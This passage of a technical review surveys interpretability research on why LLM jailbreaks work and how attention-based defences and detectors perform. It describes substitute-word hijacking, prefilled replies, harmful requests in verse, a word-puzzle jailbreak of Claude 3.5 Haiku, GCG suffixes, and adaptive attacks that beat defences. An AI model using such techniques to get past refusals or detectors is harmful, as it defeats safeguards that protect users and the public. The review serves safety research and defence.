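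A jailbreak can also replace a harmful word with a harmless one and use the surrounding text to give the substitute the harmful meaning. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) traced the substitute's meaning through the layers of Llama-3-8B. At layer 12, where the refusal direction has its strongest effect, the word still had its ordinary meaning. The harmful meaning appeared only in later layers. The researchers suspect that refusal is determined too early for the harmful meaning to affect it.

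They also offer a second explanation, that the word's vector mixes both meanings, with enough of the harmful one to produce an answer but too little to trigger a refusal. Results from Gemma-3-27B favour this explanation. One sentence using the word in its new sense was enough to get harmful answers, while further sentences made refusals more common. If the only problem were that refusal came too early, further sentences should make refusals more common only by making the new meaning appear sooner. Under either explanation, attention brings context to the word as it normally does, and refusal fails because of what the model does with the result.

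### Continuing a reply that has already begun

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a jailbreak that depends on the position of a short phrase that opens an agreeable answer. Models usually refuse when the phrase is at the end of the user's message. They comply much more often when it comes after the marker that ends the user's turn, as though the model had already begun to reply.

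Prefilling the reply works very differently from a GCG suffix, which acts mainly by changing the model's activations at the template tokens. The prefilled words come after the template, so causal masking prevents them from changing those activations, including any refusal signal there. Prefilling must therefore stop the refusal at the reply's own tokens.

Deng and colleagues looked for the responsible attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B. They first used activation patching to find the ten heads that seemed to matter most. They describe copying a head's output from the jailbreak run into the ordinary run and giving the head a high score if the model's predictions stay close to the ordinary ones. But a head with no influence would then score best. The score would make sense if they copied in the other direction, so the mistake may be only in the description.

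They then set each of the ten heads' outputs to zero during the jailbreak. If the success rate rose, they called the head a safety head, and if it fell, a continuation head. They also multiplied the heads' outputs by five. With three heads of each kind in Llama-2, the attack success rate on AdvBench changed from 16.0% to:

| Change to three heads | Safety heads | Continuation heads | Random heads |
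|---|---|---|---|
| Output set to zero | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| Output multiplied by five | 4.4% | 64.2% | not given |

The effects in the first row go in opposite directions because of how the researchers sorted the heads. The comparison with random heads is more informative, because it shows that these few heads have an unusually large effect. The second row tests the sorting better, since amplifying a head was not guaranteed to have the opposite effect to removing it.

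Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak comes from a competition between the model's earlier-learned tendency to continue text and its later safety training. The evidence is stronger for the safety heads than for the continuation heads. With three continuation heads removed, the success rate stayed at 70% to 77% of its original level on all three sets of requests, so most of the successful jailbreaks don't depend on those heads. Amplifying them can produce many more jailbreaks, but five times the normal output is far outside what a head produces in ordinary use. The replies were also only 32 tokens long, so some that counted as successes might have turned into refusals later.

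The two models' safety heads also seem to do different things. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether a request was harmful, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. Removing Llama-2's safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. Removing Qwen2.5's left the share at 97.1%, but multiplying their output by five cut it to 44.6%. They infer that Llama-2's safety heads help it recognise harm, while Qwen2.5's produce refusals and interfere with answering the question when their output is too strong. General damage from such strong amplification would also explain the drop in Qwen2.5.

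Deng and colleagues test what these heads output but don't report whether the jailbreak changes where they attend. The results therefore fit the carrier and injection claims at least as well as the dilution claim. In their introduction, they include adversarial suffixes among the attacks that exploit continuation, but they leave for future work whether suffixes involve the same competition between heads. Running a GCG jailbreak with these safety heads amplified would be an easy first check.

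### Harmful requests in verse

Models often comply with a harmful request in verse that they would refuse in prose. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, using Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off. They took 1,197 harmful prompts from a public safety benchmark and had another model write 1,200 poetic versions. Three language models judged the replies, and people checked the results. Qwen3 gave unsafe replies to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems.

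The researchers recorded attention from the first 50 tokens of each reply back to the prompt. For each prompt token, they kept only the highest weight among the 40 heads in each layer. They then averaged these weights for each combination of three reply stages, four layer groups and six kinds of prompt token, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation, which gave 72 numbers per prompt.

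A simple classifier using those numbers could tell poetry from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Predicting whether the reply would be unsafe was much harder, with accuracy of 67.3% within prose and 65.8% within poetry, where guessing would give about 50%. More flexible classifiers did no better. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that poetry changes how the model processes a prompt, but that the computation determining safety probably lies largely outside attention, for instance in the MLPs.

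Length may explain much of the first result, as with the earlier measurements of attention to sensitive words, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. Testing a classifier that uses only prompt length would show how much of the 98.5% comes from length.

The second result is weak evidence that attention doesn't matter. Keeping only the highest weight in each layer hides what individual heads do, and one of the four groups combines layers 7 to 39, which probably include most of the computation behind refusal. The low accuracy is even more suspicious because the researchers measured attention while the model was already writing its reply, and the model should attend to the prompt quite differently when refusing than when giving a detailed harmful answer. If the 72 numbers barely reflect that difference, they are probably too coarse to detect a change in a few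 important heads.

The experiments on wording give more evidence about the cause. The researchers removed poetic devices from the poems and added them to prose, testing 30 pairs of prompts each time. On average, changing one device switched about 16% of replies between safe and unsafe. Removing rhyme turned the replies to 5 of the 30 poems into refusals, while adding it to prose turned 7 of the 30 refusals into unsafe replies. But in those seven cases, adding rhyme had required replacing an explicit harmful word with a milder one, and the researchers attribute the unsafe replies to that substitution. When they put explicit terms back into the poems and took them out of the prose, the replies changed in line with this explanation.

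The model seems to rely partly on familiar harmful words when it refuses, and a poem can avoid those words while keeping its meaning clear. Altered tokens cause a similar failure, in which the model can still interpret the request but the request no longer has the form it had in safety training. Because the word that would normally contribute most to refusal is missing from the poem, there may be nothing to draw attention away from.

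### Tracing a whole computation

Researchers can try to trace everything that leads to a particular word of a reply, rather than measuring attention or altering chosen heads. They train a transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs whose features are easier to interpret. They calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the next word, and draw the result as an attribution graph. The usual method keeps the attention weights fixed from the original run, so a graph can show what moved between two positions but not why a head attended there.

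Anthropic's researchers used this method on a partly successful jailbreak of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked how to make whatever the puzzle spelled. The model solved the puzzle, began to give instructions and refused only after its first sentence.

The graph for the first word of the reply showed separate groups of features supplying different letters, which came together only in the output. The model did not form an internal representation of the weapon before then, so it had no harmful request to recognise. At that stage, there was probably very little refusal signal that a shift in attention could have weakened.

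The model still didn't refuse after writing the weapon's name. At that word, two features that may relate to harmful requests or refusals were active at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels for a plain version of the request. The researchers suggest that the attention heads hadn't connected the weapon's name with the user's request for instructions. To test this, they artificially activated a feature for making that weapon. The model could then refuse immediately, provided they let its attention weights change in response. Activating more general features for the word raised the probability of a refusal to 6% at most.

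If they are right, this jailbreak works partly because attention fails to combine two pieces of information at different positions. Unlike dilution, this failure could happen however much attention the prompt receives in total.

The later refusal also depended on attention. Features that mark the start of a new sentence helped cause it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model mostly refused more directly if the attention weights were held fixed, but carried on complying if the weights could change. A graph built on fixed attention would therefore have led readers to expect the wrong result. Within a sentence, the model was very likely to finish what it had begun, which fits the idea that continuing text competes with refusing. The interventions make this evidence unusually detailed, but it all comes from one prompt.

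In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to compare many prompts. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 30 attack prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt, and drew a graph for each prompt. Four attacks succeeded, and all four led from a harmless subject to a harmful one through a related idea. Direct instructions to ignore the rules, invented personas and hypothetical framings all failed.

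Of four measures of how the graphs differed, only path rerouting clearly went with success. A path is a chain of features, and its strength $A$ is the product of the strengths of its links. For each of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph, the researchers calculated

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{harmless}}|}{A_{\text{harmless}}}$$

and took the average. If a path has two links of strength 0.5 and 0.4, then $A$ is 0.20. If the attack weakens the first link to 0.1, $A$ falls to 0.04 and $R$ is 0.8.

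This average correlated with success at 0.461 (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.722). The p-value was 0.010, or 0.04 after a simple correction for having tried four measures. Among the 11 prompts that moved between related subjects, the four successes scored between 0.88 and 1.49, and the seven failures scored at most 0.67.

Wagle and colleagues interpret this as attacks sending the computation around the safety mechanisms. But $R$ measures only how much the old paths change, and they can change without new ones replacing them. Three of the four successes also scored above 1, which requires some old paths to have more than doubled in strength or reversed in sign, and it is hard to describe those changes as avoiding the old paths.

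Another difficulty is that each attack was paired with a harmless prompt, so the two graphs differ because of the harmful subject as well as the jailbreak. Comparing each attack with a plain version of its own harmful request, as Kumar and Ahuja did with their jailbreaks, would separate the two effects. The four successes are also somewhat uncertain, because the replies in the analysis were ten tokens long and one began by describing the model as responsible and ethical. The researchers report that this reply went on to give technical content, but with so few successes, a single wrong label could change the correlation considerably.

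The graphs reveal little about attention. Their features come from MLPs in at most the first ten of the model's 32 layers, and an error term absorbs everything else, including what the attention heads contribute. In a test on ten prompts, the reconstructed model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.0014 with the error term and by 46.96 without it, so the close match depends almost entirely on the error term, which nobody can interpret.

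The researchers also tried to stop the four successful attacks by removing the three features that each had activated most strongly, but all four attacks still worked. This counts against the idea that a handful of features causes the jailbreak, but the test covered only four attacks and removed only about 15% of the activity they had added. Wagle and colleagues also acknowledge that a very active feature need not have much effect. An intervention that worked half the time would still fail against all four attacks about 6% of the time.

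They later ran the same analysis on 500 more pairs, and the attack succeeded in 42 of them, but this couldn't confirm the correlation. The two prompts in each pair were on unrelated subjects, and their graphs had almost no features in common. With no shared paths to compare, the rerouting score was zero for all 500 pairs. The researchers rightly treat this as a limit of the measure. The original finding therefore still rests on four successful attacks in one model.

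### Which jailbreaks resemble suffixes

The best candidates for a shared mechanism are jailbreaks that surround an intact request with other text. The others fail to fit the attention account in different ways:

| Jailbreak | What seems to weaken refusal | Shared mechanism with suffixes? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable searched text, many-shot prompts | Attention to the request falls, though text before the request can also change its meaning | Probably in part |
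| Altered tokens or spelling | Safety training doesn't carry over to unfamiliar tokens | Apparently not, but nobody has measured attention |
| Harmless word with a new meaning | The harmful meaning forms too late or too weakly | Apparently not |
| Supplied start of a reply | The reply's own tokens favour continuing | Not in how it begins, since the template's state is unchanged |
| Poetry | Familiar harmful words are missing | Probably not, on coarse evidence |
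| Word puzzle | The model doesn't combine the parts of the request in time | Apparently not, from one case |

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a vector from the activations of one class of jailbreak and found that it could make other classes less effective too. They suggest that different jailbreaks may work through similar internal mechanisms. The result would also make sense if different mechanisms all weakened the refusal signal, because strengthening that signal should restore refusals whatever had weakened it. Researchers could test this by restoring the normal attention weights in the heads that write the refusal signal, separately for each class of jailbreak. If that brought refusals back for suffixes and many-shot prompts but not for poems or misspellings, these classes would share only their final effect, a weaker refusal signal.

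## Defences as tests of the explanation

If a jailbreak works by disturbing attention, undoing the disturbance should restore refusals without much harm to ordinary conversations. Researchers have built two defences on this idea. Ben-Tov and colleagues shrink the strongest contributions that the user's text makes to the chat template tokens, while Hu and colleagues make attention more concentrated. Both defences stop many jailbreaks and reduce general ability only slightly.

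A defence can also work for reasons its designers didn't intend. GCG fits a suffix to one exact model, so even an arbitrary change to the model's computation might stop the suffix from working. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, relies on this fragility. It makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the replies, without correcting anything in particular. To learn about the cause of a jailbreak from a successful defence, we need to know what the defence changes and whether an equally large change elsewhere would also have worked.

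### Shrinking the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues call their defence Hijacking Suppression. It considers every value contribution from the user's text to the template tokens, picks the 1% with the highest attention weights, and multiplies those by 0.1:

$$a_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j \;\rightarrow\; 0.1\; a_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

It does this for every prompt and makes no attempt to identify a suffix.

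The researchers tested the defence on 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes for each of three small models. They chose 60% successful jailbreaks, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases, so the starting success rate of 60% does not measure how often GCG works. They also measured general ability with MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of an older model on 805 harmless instructions.

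| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points | −2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.7 points | −1.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |

These results are hard to explain by dilution alone, because the defence doesn't give the request any of its attention back. Take the head from the earlier worked example, where the suffix reduces the request's weight from 0.75 to 0.30 and the request's value is +2 along the refusal direction. If the defence shrinks the suffix's contribution, the head's output changes as follows:

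| Suffix's value along the refusal direction | No suffix | With suffix | With suffix and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (dilution only) | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −1 (dilution and injection) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.54 |

Within this head, the defence undoes most of the injection but leaves the dilution unchanged. It would also undo most of the effect if the suffix wrote in an unrelated direction that a later MLP responded to, so its success is also consistent with the carrier claim.

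Dilution could still contribute over several layers. Once the template's vectors contain less from the suffix, their queries in higher layers may return to normal, and the template may attend to the request again. When the defence shrinks a very large contribution, it also makes everything else relatively larger after rescaling. Measuring the request's share of attention in each layer, with and without the defence, would show how much of that share the defence restores.

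Another possible explanation is that the suffixes are fragile, though the knockout results count somewhat against this. When the researchers blocked the suffix's paths to tokens other than the template, only a few jailbreaks failed, so these suffixes can survive some disruption. A closer control would be to shrink a random 1% of the contributions to the template, or a different set with the same total attention weight.

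Ben-Tov and colleagues also report that suffixes tend to work on more requests when the search for them encourages hijacking, so strengthening or weakening the supposed cause changes how well the suffixes work.

Every test prompt contained a GCG suffix, so the results don't show how the defence affects other prompts. In a plain harmful request, the strongest contributions to the template may come from the request itself. If one of those makes the model refuse, shrinking it to a tenth of its size could weaken the refusal. The defence needs testing on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks without a suffix before anyone can say that it makes a model safer overall.

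### Concentrating attention

Hu and colleagues take a different approach with Attention Sharpening. They divide the attention scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 before applying the softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that position $i$ gives to prompt token $j$. The new weights are

$$a'_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{m \in \text{prompt}} a_{im}\Big)\; \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{m \in \text{prompt}} \exp(s_{im}/T)}$$

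The first factor keeps the total attention on the prompt the same, so the defence only changes how the prompt's tokens share it.

Whether this helps the request depends on how the suffix attracts attention. With $T = 0.5$, each exponentiated score is squared. Suppose that the request is a single token with an exponentiated score of 6 and the template a single token with a score of 2. A suffix can reach a total of 12 with sixty weak tokens of 0.2 each or with one strong token:

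| Suffix | Request's weight before | Request's weight after | Suffix's weight before | Suffix's weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty tokens of 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| One token of 12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The request has the same weight in both cases before sharpening, but sharpening almost triples that weight in the first case and cuts it by a third in the second. If the head also had an attention sink with an exponentiated score of 72, sharpening would cut the request's weight from about 0.065 to 0.007, even with the weak suffix tokens. Sharpening therefore can't restore attention to the request in every head.

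Hu and colleagues expect the defence to work whether attention concentrates on the request or on the jailbreak text. In the first case, the model should detect the harm and refuse. In the second, it may not process the request well enough to give a relevant harmful answer.

In the second explanation, the attack fails because the request gets less attention, which is nearly the opposite of the dilution claim. A successful defence therefore can't confirm that restoring attention restores refusal. The dilution claim predicts a refusal and the second explanation predicts an irrelevant answer, but both count as failed attacks in the success rate. Sorting the failed replies into these two groups and checking where attention went in each would test the dilution claim much better than the success rate does.

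The researchers tested sharpening on prompts that had already worked, collected from GCG, two methods that produce readable jailbreaks, and many-shot prompts. The undefended success rate is therefore 100% by construction. They compared sharpening with SmoothLLM and with Token Highlighter, which finds the tokens that seem most important to a jailbreak and shrinks their vectors. These are the success rates that remained:

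| Model | Attention Sharpening | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 76% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 64% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 28% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Average | 51% | 48% | 29% |

Sharpening lowered the average AlpacaEval score from 83.2% to 80.7%, and Token Highlighter barely changed it. SmoothLLM stopped the most jailbreaks but lowered the score to 66.1%.

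About half of the jailbreaks survived sharpening. Some of the others might have failed on a second attempt even without the defence, because the models' output was partly random and the test included only prompts that had worked before. Rerunning the same prompts on the undefended models would measure this effect.

All three defences did worst on Mistral and second worst on Qwen, although they change very different things. Some models may have weaker refusals even after a defence disrupts the jailbreak. The differences between models are therefore poor evidence that sharpening corrects a specific fault in attention.

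Hu and colleagues also measured attention while increasing the strength of two defences, Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM. The jailbreaks succeeded less often and the attention rate rose, as the dilution claim predicts. But the injection claim predicts the same result because both defences alter the tokens, as it did when the researchers masked parts of the jailbreak text.

### Attackers who know the defence

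Both defences looked reasonably good against suffixes made for undefended models, but an attacker who knows about a defence can search for a suffix that gets past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that most of the published defences it tested failed against attacks adapted to them.

Hu and colleagues ran an adaptive test, repeating GCG with sharpening switched on so that the search could adjust to it. Without sharpening, GCG succeeded on 42% of requests on average over the four models. With sharpening, the rate fell to 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. At 0.2, the rate fell most for Qwen2.5-7B, from 63% to 11%, but only from 11% to 9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

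This result is better evidence about the cause than the test on ready-made prompts. If sharpening had only broken suffixes that fitted the original model too closely, a new search should have found others that fitted the sharpened model just as well, but in Qwen it mostly didn't.

But GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to try, and very concentrated attention can make gradients less useful, because when one token has nearly all of a head's attention, a small change in the scores hardly changes the weights. So there might still be working suffixes that GCG had trouble finding, and a search that doesn't depend on gradients would help to settle this. The strongest protection, at a temperature of 0.2, also noticeably reduced the quality of replies to harmless instructions, by more than the 2.4 points lost in the main comparison.

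Ben-Tov and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about Hijacking Suppression. Their suffixes came from searches on undefended models, so an attacker who searched against the defence might succeed much more often than the reported 9% to 24%. Such a search would also test the explanation. If every successful suffix must contribute heavily to the template through a few high attention weights, suffixes that beat the defence should be hard to find. If the search easily found suffixes that worked in some other way, that would suggest GCG usually relies on hijacking but doesn't require it.

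### Recognising an attack without repairing the failure

Some defences try only to detect an attack, so that other software can block it. Detection is easier than repairing the cause, because a detector can use anything that tends to accompany an attack. For example, GCG suffixes are very improbable as text, and a filter can catch many of them on that basis alone. The filter's success doesn't show that improbability stops a model from refusing, and an accurate detector based on attention is similarly weak evidence that attention causes the failure.

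*Attention Tracker* (2024) introduced an attention-based detector for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email. For each head, the detector compares the attention that the last token gives to the user's instruction, $A(I)$, with the attention it gives to the data, $A(D)$:

$$\mathrm{FS} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)}$$

If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the instruction and 0.10 on the data, its focus score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The method averages this score over heads whose focus on the instruction fell sharply in a set of example attacks, and flags a prompt when the average is low.

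*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the method on five open models. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.97 on short prompts, close to the original results, but 0.57 on tasks from AgentDojo, where a model acting for a user reads long tool outputs. Choosing the heads again using AgentDojo examples raised the average only to 0.62.

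The likely reason is that attention doesn't always shift the way the method assumes. On the short prompts, almost every useful head in Qwen2-1.5B attended less to the user's instruction during an attack, but on AgentDojo, 42% of the heads attended more to it. Attention Tracker discards such heads. A simple classifier that Kawasaki and Lee used, which could learn from shifts in both directions, reached an accuracy of 0.94 on AgentDojo. However, the AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, and about a quarter of the heads often changed direction when the researchers resampled the training data.

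Attention therefore contained useful information about these attacks, but a fall in attention to the user's instruction didn't reliably indicate an attack. A classifier trained on one kind of task did much worse on AgentDojo, with accuracies of 0.62 to 0.65, so the pattern seems to depend heavily on the setting.

Prompt injection is only partly comparable to a jailbreak. An injection succeeds when the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's, so attention to the user's instruction would naturally fall, but a jailbroken model still has to answer the user's request. The labels in these tests also record whether an attack is present, not whether it succeeds, so the scores can't show what separates successful attacks from failed ones.

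### Reading the signal that survives

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* builds a detector from attention heads' outputs instead of their attention patterns. It relies on the finding that many heads still respond to harm during successful jailbreaks. The detector measures each head's output along the refusal direction at the end of the instruction and scores it against the head's usual output for harmless prompts. It then averages the highest scores among the heads that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold.

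The researchers call the detector training-free because they don't train a model for it, though they do need labelled examples to choose the heads and the threshold. They tested it on ten public datasets and compared it with dedicated safety classifiers such as WildGuard. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts:

| Dataset | Detector in Llama-3-8B | WildGuard |
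|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Adversarial | 0.891 | 0.922 |
| SALAD-Bench | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.943 | 0.978 |
| ToxicChat | 0.804 | 0.707 |
| All ten, weighted by size | 0.888 | 0.880 |

The detector scored 0.008 higher than WildGuard overall, but WildGuard did better on all three datasets of adversarial prompts, the first three in the table. ToxicChat, which consists of real user conversations and has about a fifth of the total weight, adds about 0.019 to the detector's score relative to WildGuard's, more than the detector's overall lead. With Llama-2-7B, the detector scored only 0.752 overall and 0.649 on SALAD-Bench.

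We learn more about how jailbreaks work by comparing the detector with the models' own refusals. When the researchers counted a refusal by Gemma-2B as a prediction that the prompt was harmful, the model scored 0.270 on SALAD-Bench, while the detector scored 0.976 using the same model. Information about harm was therefore available inside the model for many prompts that it didn't refuse.

This counts against the version of dilution in which the model loses all information about the harm. It is compatible with a narrower version, in which only some heads lose that information, and with both the injection and carrier claims. The detector doesn't restore the output of the suppressed heads, so it can't show which of these prevented the refusal. To test the cause, researchers could use the surviving signal to restore that output and check whether the model then refuses.

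Its results on adversarial datasets are also weaker evidence of robustness than they may seem, because people designed those prompts to get past refusals or other safeguards, not this detector. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to lower its score while still getting a harmful answer. If that proved very difficult, the detector might be measuring something the model needs to answer the request at all.

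### False refusals and practical use

A defence that restores refusals can also cause unwanted ones. AlpacaEval would detect refusals of obviously harmless instructions, since a refusal would usually lose the comparison. It is less suited to finding refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Neither Ben-Tov and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report a separate test of such requests, so the small losses in their scores don't rule out false refusals of this kind.

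The share of a detector's alarms that are false depends on how many of the prompts it checks are harmful. The ten datasets in the study of surviving signals contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, while most everyday requests are harmless. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If it checks 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, it will flag 90 harmful prompts and 4,995 harmless ones, so more than 98% of its alarms will be false.

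All these experiments used open models and prepared sets of prompts, so they don't show how well the defences would work in a public service. The defences also need access to the model's internals, which normally only the developer of a closed model has. *Attention Tracker* suggests that developers could share summary figures such as focus scores.

The defences also differ in how much computation and memory they need. Hu and colleagues count no extra passes through the model for sharpening, and 20 times the usual number for SmoothLLM. Reading attention weights can take a lot of memory, because common software avoids storing them. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, storing them raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Most of that increase may be avoidable, since their detector uses only the weights at the last token.
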